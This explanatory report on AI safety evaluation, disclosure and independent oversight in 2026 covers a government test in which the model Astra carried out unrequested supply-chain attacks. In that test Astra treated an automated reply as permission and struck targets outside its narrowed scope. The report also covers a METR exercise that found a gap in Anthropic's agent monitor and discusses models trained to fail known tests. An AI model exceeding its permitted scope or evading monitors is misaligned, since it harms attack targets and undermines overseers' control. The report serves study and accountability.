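In the simulation, Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If Astra and Sol had equal numbers of runs, each had at least 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol at that minimum. Even with so few runs, a gap this large in Astra's direction would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the two models were equally likely to attack. The gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 could easily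 be due to chance. Both comparisons treat the runs as independent and would overstate the evidence if many runs repeated the same few scenarios.

Astra often requested permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of these cases could be called misunderstandings, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated outside targets after the institute rewrote the instructions to limit the test to listed, local parts of the environment.

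The main limitation, according to the institute, is that Astra may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently. This could bias the result in either direction. A model that knows it is in a game might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or it might behave better than it otherwise would.

OpenAI reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. In one OpenAI test, Sol often attacked a forbidden target and Astra never did. Both findings could be right, since the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI later added to the system card an explanation of how its test related to the model's training. If the training included similar situations, Astra's result would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A reader who had only OpenAI's summary would think that Astra was simply the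 safer model.

### When the results appear

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and Astra before the companies announced or released them, but published its main findings afterwards. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. UK AISI had published its evaluation by 14 April, when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that it backed up Anthropic's claims. Astra began reaching customers on 3 September. UK AISI published the simulation results 25 days after that date and the Zero Energy results 89 days after it.

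A week's delay matters little for a model that only selected partners can use. It was more serious for Astra, because its first customers had to decide how much freedom to give the model without knowing that it had attacked outside targets in nearly a third of simulated runs. OpenAI may have known, since the institute aims to report back before release. The institute may have needed the time to finish its analysis, but it could have published a short warning on launch day.

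Companies also mention the institute's work when they describe their own precautions. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents joint red teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse as evidence that cooperation makes products safer. That may well be right. OpenAI gives an example from the American side, where CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT agent and combined them with a trick on the model itself to create an attack that worked about half the time. But companies choose which findings to include in these accounts.

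The Zero Energy result is more useful as a check on a company's claim because UK AISI published it itself. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* treats it as support for OpenAI's rating of the Astra models as Critical for cyberattack, but the support is only partial. OpenAI's experts and the security company Irregular had got different results against hardened targets, but a government tester then watched Astra break into a hardened network without help. OpenAI's definition of Critical, however, concerns real systems that people defend. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

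### Influence without a veto

UK AISI can't stop a release. It said in its 2024 policy that it is "not a regulator", that companies remain responsible for their release decisions, and that it doesn't aim to label any model safe. OpenAI released Astra after the institute's tests, with the cyber filters switched on. Those filters are designed to block the behaviour seen in the simulation, though the institute thought monitoring and isolating the model might also be needed.

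Because access is voluntary, a company that disliked a report could withhold its next model. That gives the institute a reason to soften its reports. Its publication of the Astra results suggests that it doesn't soften them much, and OpenAI's models still appeared in its tests two months later. A company that withdrew would also have to explain why, which would be awkward after years of citing the partnership as a sign of responsibility.

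The government can warn potential targets of an attack without any company's permission. On the day the Zero Energy results came out, the NCSC advised British organisations to take legacy systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget.

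## Encryption weaknesses reported privately to the US government

On 2 December 2026, the day after Britain's cyber agency gave that advice, the NSA warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of encryption in current use. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They haven't said which systems are weak or how their models found the weaknesses. Anthropic had published four papers about a different kind of encryption on 30 November, and for several days most outsiders couldn't tell the published work from the secret findings.

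### The encryption at issue

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over a line that anyone may be tapping. It relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to undo. In one common version, each computer picks a secret number, puts it through such a calculation and sends the result openly. Each then combines its own secret number with the other's result, and both get the same key. An eavesdropper sees both results but can't get the key without undoing one of the calculations. Digital signatures rely on similar calculations and let a browser check that it has reached the real bank, or a phone check that an update comes from its maker.

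Most of this has long relied on RSA or on elliptic curves. To break RSA, an attacker must find two large prime numbers from their product. Elliptic-curve systems start from a point on a curve and jump along it a secret number of times, and an attacker must work out that number from the end point. On a well-chosen 256-bit curve, the best published attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could break both systems, but nobody has built one.

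Post-quantum encryption runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. The US standards body NIST has published several post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break them, an attacker must, roughly speaking, find the grid point closest to a given location. Their lattices are "structured", with repeating patterns that keep the keys fairly small. Even so, agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with a common version of ML-KEM, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve method (Patton and Schwabe, 2025, *Prepping for post-quantum*).

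A spy can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later. A message sent in 2027 that must stay secret until 2047 is therefore at risk from an attack that becomes possible in 2035. Signatures are less exposed, because an attacker can use a forged signature only after learning how to make one.

### The lattice papers of 30 November

Word of the lattice result spread among researchers after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). According to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he was virtually certain AI companies were holding back major cryptographic discoveries. Two days later he wrote that a theoretical breakthrough was coming but would not endanger systems in use, and the rumours continued to grow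 despite this.

On Sunday 29 November an Anthropic security engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that he then said the group was independent and that his post wasn't an announcement. The same day Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title. Because a title is only a few words, people can hash likely candidates until one matches, and somebody had recovered this one by early on Monday. Anthropic had published hashes of its Mythos Preview reports in April, but those were hashes of whole reports, which are practically impossible to guess.

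Anthropic published the papers that evening. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for some of the structured-lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm is faster than any previously known method for very large keys, but much slower for the key sizes used in practice.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose the old attack on a key of size *n* takes 2 to the power *n*/8 steps, and the new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)³. At *n* = 1,024, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰. At *n* = 32,768, the old attack takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one takes 2³³⁷⁵, so the new attack is faster, although both take too many steps to ever finish.

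Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the review group, said that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall well short of breaking the weakest versions of the two standards (ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Several of the group's 21 members had seen the work in advance. The group expected that researchers might improve the attack, but recommended that organisations continue moving to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic said that its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen somewhat, while the other three papers had raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

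Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic released the papers, along with proofs of the main claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Outsiders can therefore check the findings. In July, Anthropic had also published improved attacks on HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use.

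Many people were relieved, and some were annoyed. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure firm, called the release a "nothingburger". Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). On the day of the release, Kobeissi had reassured the public that the result didn't affect Bitcoin or Ethereum as currently deployed, which is correct for the lattice papers.

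### The warnings of 2 December

By early Wednesday afternoon, the NSA had published one statement alone and another with the cyber agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. In its own statement, the NSA said that the companies' discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the joint statement, the three bodies said that recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two, according to its story in The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026).

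Nobody had yet said publicly that the warning wasn't about lattices. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that it concerned a different discovery, but wouldn't name the companies involved (Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

Late that evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a statement backing the government's call for faster migration to post-quantum standards. Arab News quoted Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, as saying "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it". On Thursday Google and Mozilla announced plans to move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. On Friday OpenAI's Mark Chen denied a claim, made jokingly by the former drug-company executive Martin Shkreli, that someone had proved ordinary computers could efficiently do anything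 a quantum computer can.

OpenAI and Anthropic cleared up part of the confusion on Saturday 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said that their researchers, working separately, had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that the internet relies on. A software patch can't remove these weaknesses because they lie in the mathematics itself, so users have to replace the affected method. The companies also said the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers, didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

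### What is known about the secret findings

An unnamed source cited by NBC News said unreleased research had sharply shortened the time attackers would need to develop the ability to break two elliptic curves, P-256 and Curve25519, but that RSA was unaffected (HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*). This single account is the best available indication of which systems are affected. The two curves protect a large share of secure web connections and messages. NBC also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had found the flaws, and the companies' own statement confirms that part of its report.

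The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda similarly concluded from the NSA's technical guidance that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that RSA and stronger curves could serve as a stopgap. But the guidance is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA didn't say any of the algorithms it listed for removal had been broken, and that it had approved none of them for national security systems. Its previous list of approved algorithms already left out 256-bit curves and accepted 3,072-bit RSA, so the agency might have written much the same guidance without any discovery.

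Google's and Mozilla's decision to leave P-256 the next day is better evidence, because changing a browser's encryption costs money and risks breaking websites. They may have had private information, or they may have drawn the same conclusion as Valsorda. Prince, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. His advice contradicts NBC's source on RSA, unless he kept it broad to avoid revealing which one was weak.

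| Question | Confirmed by the companies or the government | From unnamed sources or inference | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | | Whether they found the same ones; whether other companies reported any |
| Which systems are weak? | Some now in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | P-256 and Curve25519, but not RSA | The full list |
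| How bad is it? | No immediate threat to the public | A much shorter time until attackers can break the two curves | The cost of an attack; whether it needs a quantum computer |
| When did it happen? | "In recent months" | | Dates of discovery and of the first report to the government |
| Which models were involved? | Unreleased ones | | Their names, and whether the companies have since released them |

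### Whether both government statements can be true

The two statements don't contradict each other, because a threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread. The joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so it would be accurate even if someone could already break a few selected keys. The NSA's "significant threat" also included quantum computers, while the joint statement covered only the AI advances.

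The statements also had different audiences. The NSA was addressing the owners of national security systems, which are used for intelligence, military command or classified data, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Hostile states have strong reasons to record such data, which often has to stay secret for decades, whereas a shopper's card number is worthless to a thief once the card has expired.

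The table below is for a 256-bit elliptic curve and an attacker whose huge computing cluster can carry out 10¹⁵ steps a second, a rate assumed only for illustration.

| Steps needed to break one key | Time per key | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ (best published attack) | about 10¹⁶ years | No threat without a quantum computer |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40 million years | A serious mathematical surprise, but no practical danger yet |
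| 2⁸⁰ | 38 years | Unsafe for long-lived secrets |
| 2⁷⁰ | 14 days | A rich state could break about 26 chosen keys a year |
| 2⁶⁰ | 19 minutes | An immediate and fairly widespread threat |

If officials were candid, the joint statement rules out the last row, and the NSA's warning would be odd if the first row were correct. The rows between fit both statements, and they range from a theorem of interest to mathematicians to a working tool for spies. The weakness may also be of another kind, such as a way to break the curves with a smaller quantum computer than experts had thought necessary. Nobody could use such a method today, and "shortened the timeline" would be a natural description of it.

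OpenAI and Anthropic said they would replace the weak encryption in their own systems by mid-2027 rather than several years from now, and would finish critical systems sooner. This schedule is consistent with a danger that they expect within a few years, or one so uncertain that they would rather not wait. Replacing the encryption early is expensive, and they probably would not bother if they knew only of a harmless theoretical result. If they expected attacks within weeks, they would be unlikely to leave ordinary systems exposed until mid-2027. Concern for their reputations may also have played a part, since they could hardly have urged everyone else to hurry while keeping their own old schedule.

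Britain reacted more calmly. Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC, urged organisations with valuable data or critical systems to keep to the agency's existing timetable and complete their most urgent work by 1 January 2031. For most users he recommended "a measured approach". British officials either knew the details and judged the existing deadlines adequate, or hadn't received enough detail to change them.

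The NSA also had a routine reason to publish advice that week. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that the advisory came 30 days before 1 January 2027, when quantum-resistant algorithms become mandatory in new purchases for national security systems. But the deadline doesn't explain why the agency mentioned AI companies' discoveries.

### The choice to withhold

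OpenAI and Anthropic said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and had since been in "close consultation on what to disclose and when". This leaves unclear whether officials could veto publication or only advise against it. The companies didn't describe the findings as classified, but said they had restricted access to them and would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates.

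The case for withholding the methods is strong. Nobody can fix the mathematics, and replacing the weak systems will take years, so a published attack would remain useful for a long time, especially against recorded traffic. Withholding the names of the affected systems is harder to justify. A name might steer rival researchers towards the weakness, but NBC's report and the browser makers' announcements have already done that to some extent. Organisations that can replace all their old encryption don't need the names, since post-quantum standards solve the problem whichever system is weak, but a hospital that can afford to replace only some of its encryption this year needs to know which systems to replace first.

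The dates are the hardest detail to justify withholding on security grounds. Knowing that a company found a weakness in August rather than October wouldn't help an attacker much, but it would show how long officials and companies waited before warning anyone, and whether "promptly" was accurate. The companies may fear that rivals would connect a date with a particular model, but neither has given a reason for withholding the dates.

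Secrecy also left people badly informed about the danger. On 30 November Anthropic said that its lattice results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. This was accurate, but Anthropic had almost certainly found the other weaknesses by then, since the NSA announced them less than two days later. Many readers took a statement about four papers as reassurance about encryption generally. thezvi observed that critics had assumed from the harmless lattice result that nothing else was going on. Outsiders who judge a company by its publications will keep making this mistake if it publishes its harmless findings and withholds the dangerous ones.

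Bitcoin and the shares of cryptocurrency companies fell after the NSA's warning. Bitcoin uses a 256-bit elliptic curve for its signatures, though not one of the two that NBC's source named. It would be affected if the weakness was common to all such curves, but might not be if the weakness was specific to those two. Most people holding Bitcoin didn't know which was the case, though Prince and the others who had been briefed may have.

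The critics had a stronger case about the lattice papers. The mathematician Elliot Glazer said that keeping that work secret for weeks had caused needless panic. Since the attack had no practical use, Anthropic could probably have published it as soon as its reviewers had checked it, instead of telling a growing number of people who then hinted at it. Some delay was reasonable, because the reviewers needed time to establish that the attack was impractical.

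### Software flaws and the 1981 review scheme

Coordinated disclosure is security researchers' routine for handling software flaws. The finder tells the maker privately and allows a fixed period for repairs, often 90 days, before publishing. Without a deadline, the maker could keep the flaw secret indefinitely and would have little reason to fix it.

In June 2025, Microsoft researchers told AI companies that an eavesdropper could infer the subjects of encrypted chatbot conversations from the size and timing of the data. By the time the researchers published their findings in November, Microsoft and OpenAI had deployed fixes, but other companies had declined to fix the flaw or hadn't replied, according to Live Science's *Popular AI chatbots have an alarming encryption flaw*. The researchers didn't name those companies. Users of their chatbots remained exposed, though they could now read about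 the attack.

A weakness in mathematics doesn't fit this routine. Elliptic curves have no maker who could repair them, so thousands of companies would have to replace them in their own products, and telling all those companies is almost the same as telling everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore told the government, and selected firms such as Cloudflare received briefings. Those firms make sense as a choice because they can protect many customers at once. But OpenAI and Anthropic announced no date for publishing the details, so companies that are slow to migrate and officials who might prefer to wait face no pressure comparable to the 90-day deadline.

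The NSA has mixed interests because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. An unpublished weakness in a popular curve would help its codebreakers for as long as other countries kept using that curve. Its public call to migrate immediately suggests that the agency put defence first this time, though it doesn't show how long the agency had known about the weakness beforehand.

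American cryptographers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when university researchers began publishing work in a field the NSA had considered its own. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and lifted it after protests. The American Council on Education then convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, which in 1981 recommended a voluntary scheme in which researchers would send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask them to change or withhold a paper, but they could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he opposed any such restraint on academic research.

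The 2026 arrangement also appears to be voluntary, but the incentives differ. A professor in 1981 wanted to publish and needed a reason not to, whereas an AI company loses little by keeping a method secret and depends on the goodwill of a government that had forced Anthropic's best models off the market six months earlier. The NSA may also have learned something new from OpenAI and Anthropic. In 1981, it could assume that it knew more about codebreaking than academics did, and it mainly worried that they would reveal what it already knew.

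### Whether the secret will keep

OpenAI and Anthropic made their discoveries separately, and the companies pointed out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. If they found the same weakness, as NBC's report suggests, a third group with a similar model could presumably find it too. Secrecy would then give defenders some time, but perhaps not much.

Thieves could shorten it further. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that both companies' models faced serious risks from Chinese and other state-backed hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put the leading companies at or just below level 3 of 5 on the RAND Corporation's security scale, according to the Reuters summary in Daily Sabah. Level 3 should protect against organised criminals and disloyal insiders, level 4 against routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 against those states' highest-priority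 operations. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and the companies didn't immediately comment. The report is plausible, though, because Anthropic had conceded in June that a determined state had a significant chance of obtaining its unfiltered model.

RAND's scale concerns the theft of a model. A written method is easier to guard, because a company can keep it on one disconnected computer and show it to ten people. But a thief who stole the model that found the weakness could use it to search again, and would know from the NSA's announcement that there was a weakness to find. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

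### No release decision on record

Neither company has publicly tied the findings to a decision to release, delay, limit or withhold a model. In the joint statement, they said they test models' cryptographic abilities before release, but they didn't name any models or say what would happen to them. It is also unclear whether the abilities behind the findings count towards the threshold in the government's classified cyber review, because the June order doesn't make clear whether "advanced cyber capabilities" include pure mathematics.

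The only product change the companies announced is stronger safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This could hinder cryptographers, who establish that a system is safe by trying hard to break it. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people attacking cryptography with the best AI models "should be encouraged", because nothing else would make us trust it more. The safeguards may mean that more of this work has to happen inside the companies, which can then decide whether to publish it.

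## How findings the public cannot see can be checked

Withholding most of the other findings is harder to justify than withholding the encryption weaknesses. Companies and agencies usually withhold a mix of dangerous, commercially valuable and merely embarrassing material, and outsiders can't tell how much of each there is. Someone independent has to read the evidence before outsiders can trust the conclusions.

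### The case for secrecy

The most important argument for secrecy is that the details of a weapon or a jailbreak help attackers. Publishing is also irreversible, while a company that withholds a result can still release it later.

Publishing a test's questions can also ruin the test. The questions spread to web pages that companies train on, and the next model may do well because it has seen the answers. OpenAI suspected that this had affected some of Astra's results on ExploitBench. A developer could also train a model to fail a known test for a dangerous ability while leaving the ability largely intact.

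Intelligence agencies have another reason to protect their methods. If the NSA's benchmark draws on attacks it has watched foreign hackers use, or on flaws it hopes to exploit itself, publishing the questions would reveal what the agency knows. An agency that expected to publish its tests would probably leave out its best material.

These are strong reasons to hide questions, answers and techniques, but much weaker reasons to hide the number of attempts, whether the safeguards were on, who did the testing, or what the company changed afterwards. UK AISI publishes success counts while keeping its methods confidential, and the STREAM standard lists other things a company can safely report. Defenders of secrecy can reply that facts that are harmless alone can be harmful together, since a breakdown of scores by task would show attackers where a model is most useful. That supports reviewing each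 detail before release, but not withholding all of them.

### The case against secrecy

The basic objection to secret findings is that outsiders cannot test them. Readers also cannot correct for bias as they do with advertisements, because they don't know which way it leans. AI companies can gain from seeming dangerous as well as from seeming safe. A model that seems dangerous also seems powerful, which attracts investors and government customers, while a model that seems safe can be sold. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, both the decision and the judgment suited the company, though both may well have been justified.

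Officials also have interests, and if they choose which firms get a powerful model first without publishing their criteria, they can favour some firms unnoticed. The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls the list of roughly 100 approved organisations "an industrial policy without accountability". There is no public evidence that officials have favoured anyone improperly, but secrecy would conceal it if they had.

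Mistakes also go unnoticed longer when few people can look for them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and concludes that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion. That section concerned automated AI research, but a weak survey could just as easily be used to support a claim about weapons. If only Anthropic's staff had read the argument, the public might never have heard the criticism.

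Semafor's commentator, who doubted that officials had much to hide yet, concedes that governments don't use secret methods to approve drugs or test cars, and that secrecy doesn't make people trust the reviewers. But he thinks it would be wrong to infer a cover-up, because the science is young. He compares today's models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of research and regulation to make safe.

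That is a fair answer to people who suspect a cover-up, but a poor defence of a secret framework, since officials with little to hide would lose little by publishing it. The aviation comparison also supports openness, because investigators made flying safer partly by publishing the causes of crashes so that other airlines and manufacturers could avoid them. If the review mainly helps the government's own cyber operations, as the commentator also suggests, that would justify hiding what agencies learn from a model, but not their rules for selecting models and partners.

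The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. CBS News quotes the group's Tim Harper as arguing that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. This is a modest demand, because a legal interpretation would not help anyone build a weapon. Officials could object that publication would invite lawsuits and lobbying over every clause and make the framework slower to change. Those are real drawbacks, but other regulators face them too, and they are unrelated to national security.

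### Four questions about any check

Even if the evidence must stay hidden from the public, an independent reviewer can read it and report on it. The value of that report depends on who reviews the evidence, who pays them, what they are allowed to say, and what happens after a bad result.

| Check | Who sees the evidence | Who pays them | What they may say | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
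| Public threshold, secret test | Government testers | The government | The rule, and perhaps the outcome | Whatever the rule provides |
| Evaluators inside a company | The evaluators, apart from excluded categories | Mostly donors, in METR's case | Conclusions, after the company's redactions | The company decides |
| Hired auditors | The auditors | Usually the company | Depends on the law and the contract | A broken promise, or a breach of law |
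| Reports to a regulator | The regulator's staff | The public | Usually a redacted version or a summary | Possible fines |
| Briefings to Congress | Members and some staff | The public | Little, if the briefing is classified | Hearings, new laws, budget pressure |
| Whistleblowing | An insider, then an authority | The insider's employer | Only what the law protects | Possibly an investigation |

### Public thresholds with secret tests

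US export controls have long combined public thresholds with secret methods. De Mooy explains that the rules specified a length for encryption keys or a performance figure for computers, so a company could work out its obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She wants the government to handle AI similarly, publishing the types of ability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence but keeping the red-team benchmark secret.

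Anyone can check the length of an encryption key, but no comparable number exists for a model's hacking ability. The nearest equivalent is the amount of computing used in training. An earlier US federal threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. De Mooy regards such a figure as a way to choose which models to examine, not as a measure of danger, because developers keep finding more efficient methods and can cheaply improve a model after its main training. If the computing needed for a given level of hacking skill halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take only 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2028. It would then fall below the US threshold while being just as dangerous.

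De Mooy asks five questions: what makes a model "covered", how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can contest a decision, and what the public learns. She proposes a time limit for reviews, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. Agencies would pick from a fixed set of outcomes and explain their choice in writing, and the developer could appeal to another authority. The public would get yearly figures on the number, length and outcomes of reviews, and prompt notice of any restriction. If officials repeatedly failed to report, the programme would lapse or need new approval from the legislature.

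Release by default is the most debatable of these proposals, because a short-staffed agency could run out of time and let a dangerous model through. But the review is voluntary, so the change would make little difference in law and would mainly protect companies from the informal pressure that OpenAI faced over GPT-5.6. The yearly figures would show whether the review had ever led officials to object to a model. They would take very little to produce and reveal nothing about the tests.

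Even when a threshold is public, outsiders can't check whether a model was correctly judged against it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director shouldn't both set the standard and decide which models meet it, because no outside expert could then catch errors. She proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and cyber specialists, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

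These centres would be independent of the companies but less independent of the government, because under Liu's plan the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, and it already pays them under existing contracts. A centre could usefully tell the NSA in private that a benchmark question was faulty, but it seems less likely to tell the public that its sponsor had misjudged a model. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions an organisation performs. A power company that officials turned down could then at least see which criterion it had failed.

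### Evaluators inside the companies

Some companies have begun to let outside researchers work in their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such assessment to March 2026, when a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses. One was a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than a day. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

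Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced a longer arrangement in which six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was redacted.

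METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But METR still depends on companies for access, and Anthropic chooses its own reviewers. METR published a harsh review of the February report in May, and this is the best evidence that it doesn't soften its findings. Five months later Anthropic gave it more access.

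The outside experts on biological weapons have much weaker rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026), a Reuters story, describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Biological details are more dangerous than most of what METR sees. That justifies redacting them, which the higher tiers already allow, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic needs to be able to block SecureBio's conclusion.

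On nuclear risk, an evaluator with an Anthropic laptop would see only what Anthropic itself gets from the NNSA. To check the evidence behind it, the evaluator would need a security clearance, and government secrecy rules would then limit what they could publish, whatever Anthropic had promised.

Outside access also creates security risks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators who work for several companies could carry one company's secrets to another, which is why Anthropic withholds its models' architecture, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR keeps the six-person team's work separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

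### What METR could and could not publish

On 5 November 2026, METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The study wasn't about weapons or hacking, but it shows how much an evaluator with access can tell the public. It began before the October arrangement, and Anthropic had a broader right to redact, which covered any non-public information. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss.

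The main conclusion was that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up too, which would increase the danger. He may well be sincere about both reasons, but they favour the same redactions, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have removed as much for safety alone.

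METR had also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

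If Brinsa's account is right, the public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but was still misleading, because many readers would have assumed a figure of about 1.5. Only someone who had read both the public and private versions could have noticed. A published summary of a weapons test could mislead in the same way, which is a good reason to let evaluators see the private text as well as the model.

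No evaluator can stop a release, though. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel isn't perfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to report serious concerns to a named senior employee, then to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases to the government. They also want detailed public reports at least every three months. They concede that companies may be less willing to let evaluators in if those evaluators can go to the government.

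### Hired auditors

In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke this pledge by hiring a lenient auditor, or none, would not be breaking the law.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues quote as requiring large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The company hires the auditor, as it does for its financial accounts. American accounting firms must disclose in writing each year any relationships that could affect their independence. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar disclosure for AI evaluators and a ban on payments that depend on the result.

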